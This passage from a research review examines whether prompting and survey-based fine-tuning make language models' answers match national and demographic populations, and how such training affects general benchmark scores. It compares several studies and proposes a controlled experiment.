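The study has no capability scores, but comparing successive versions from the same developer gives a rough idea of capability's effect. DeepSeek V3.1 improved more than V3. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 improved by 5.9%, GPT-4.1 by 3.6% and GPT-5 by 14.3%, but GPT-4 remained closest to the six countries. A model's starting point seems to matter more. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the initial distance and the size of the reduction is 0.83. Some correlation is inevitable, because a model that starts further away has more room to improve.

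Capability may affect how much a model changes its answers without making the changes accurate. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied their answers most from country to country, but Luther and Brown conclude that the variation was too large. GPT-5's individualism score was 88 when it answered as an American and −4 when it answered as a Japanese person.

Other experiments gave different results. In the World Values Survey study, naming China improved GPT-5's cultural alignment far more than that of the largest Qwen2.5 model. Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer models towards 22 American groups, and the models generally improved, except for the smallest, ada. However, for each question they kept whichever of three prompts brought the model closest to the group. This would raise the average score even if the prompts changed the answers at random.

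On SimBench, naming a narrower group made predictions worse. Scores fell by 3.1 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, and by 1.3 for DeepSeek V3. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for gender (1.2). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. These results don't show that the benefit of naming a country or group keeps growing as models improve, though a model surely needs some capability to use such a name at all.

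### Training on surveys and cultural material

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers more durably than a prompt can. Most of the studies here use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This requires little computing power and barely changes the model's size.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,362 survey questions with answers from many groups. This reduced the gap between the models' predictions and people's answers by up to 46%, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups that weren't in the training data.

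Training aimed at a few groups can make others worse off. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10 as people of various ages, sexes, education levels and countries. They picked the five descriptions on which the Polish model Bielik 11B did worst and trained it on answers that people fitting those descriptions gave to other questions. Training on fewer than 1,200 examples reduced the model's misalignment by 16.8%, and it improved on all five descriptions. But the groups on which it did worst shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

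For example, if a model answers 5 for everyone on a scale from 1 to 10 and training moves its answer to 8, its distance from a group that always answers 10 falls from 5/9 to 2/9 of the scale. Its distance from a group that always answers 1 rises from 4/9 to 7/9. Real answers are more varied, but 39% of Americans in the survey chose 10 and 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1. One question about religion can't show whether the same trade-off occurs on other topics.

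#### Checking capability before and after

An ideal study would measure how closely a model's answers match a population's and how well it scores on general benchmarks, before and after training it on survey data. The closest studies each do part of this.

Adilazuarda and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B on World Values Survey answers from ten cultures and tested them on MMLU. The instruction-tuned model's average score fell from 45.4 to 42.8, although the paper's text describes an improvement. The base model's average fell from 35.1 to 33.6, but its ten versions ranged from 19.7 with Turkish data to 48.7 with Bengali data. Training on Turkish survey answers is unlikely to make a model worse at the subjects MMLU tests, such as biology, so it probably affected how the model handled the test.

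They measured cultural success by how well the models recognised offensive language in each culture. Survey training raised the base model's score from 23.8 to 27.2 and lowered the instruction-tuned model's from 30.0 to 28.0. Unusable replies fell from 20% to 15% for the base model and from 21% to 11% for the instruction-tuned model, so some of the apparent cultural gain was better instruction following. The versions also weren't very specific to their cultures. A version trained on one country's answers didn't consistently do better on that country's texts than versions trained on other countries' answers.

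*CulFiT* (2025) reports a better match with national values and higher scores on two common-sense tests and MMLU-Pro after training on multilingual cultural material. These results don't show whether cultural alignment and capability improved separately or together.

The best control is in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* by Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025). They had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rate how strongly statements about ten values, such as security or achievement, motivated them. For each value, they trained a version of each model to give that value's statements the lowest rating and keep its original ratings for the rest. They trained a control on the same prompts with all the original ratings. Both versions got equal training in the format, so better instruction following can't easily explain a difference between them.

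The ratings changed on statements outside the training set, and some of the change carried over to moral judgements about real quarrels posted online. For example, a model that had learned to care less about security should be more inclined to blame someone who refused a friend a risky loan. On average, judgements moved in the expected direction in all three models, most in Qwen3 8B and least in Falcon3 7B. Lowering conformity did not produce the expected shift in any model.

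Nie and colleagues also report that scores on MMLU and a test of school mathematics stayed largely the same. This is fairly good evidence that training can change a model's expressed values without changing its general capability much. It isn't evidence about the model's agreement with a population, because the researchers chose which values to lower and didn't try to match anyone's survey answers.

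#### Two model sizes after cultural training

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, applied one method of adaptation to Llama models of two sizes. GPT-4o searched the web for cultural material and turned it into training examples, and each culture got its own LoRA weights. The test was again recognising harmful texts: hate speech and offensive language in Arabic, racism and threats in Bengali. The scores are F1 averages:

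| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, original | 31.0 | 65.1 |
| Arabic, adapted | 57.2 | 67.6 |
| Bengali, original | 48.2 | 33.0 |
| Bengali, adapted | 51.5 | 50.7 |

The larger model is better in Arabic and the smaller one in Bengali, both before and after adaptation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't guarantee cultural awareness. The original Bengali scores support this, since the smaller model leads by 15 points. After adaptation it leads by only 0.8 points, which is within the variation between repeated training runs. The two models also come from different Llama releases, so size isn't the only difference.

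In both languages, the model that started lower gained far more. But in Arabic, a longer prompt that explained how to consider cultural context raised the smaller model's score from 31.0 to 56.3 without new training, almost as high as adaptation did. The model evidently already had most of the ability it needed. The same kind of prompt lowered the larger model's score in Bengali, where the model then failed to identify any threatening text correctly.

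### Default alignment or simulation ability?

Most of the changes in these experiments are in simulation ability. In SimBench, the country prompts, the survey training by Suh and colleagues and the experiment with Bielik, the model is told whom to imitate. The tests of offensive or threatening language measure cultural skill at a task with labelled answers. Only the comparison of OpenAI's base and feedback-trained models measures a change in default agreement with a population, and it has no capability check. Nie and colleagues changed default values and checked capability, but they had no population to match.

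Prompting, instruction tuning and fine-tuning all change scores meaningfully but unevenly. A prompt that raises scores for India can lower them for France, and training that raises scores for elderly Americans can lower them for elderly Chinese people. General capability explains this poorly, since an overall improvement should raise scores for most populations. A narrower skill could still explain it, because a model may learn more about one country than another.

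An experiment on default alignment could separate these explanations by combining two of the designs. Researchers would train one model on a country's survey answers and a control model on its own original answers to the same questions. They would then test both on general benchmarks and on a different survey, using survey prompts that name no country. If only the first model's answers moved towards the country's and the two models had equal benchmark scores, the difference could not be due to size, practice with the format or general capability.
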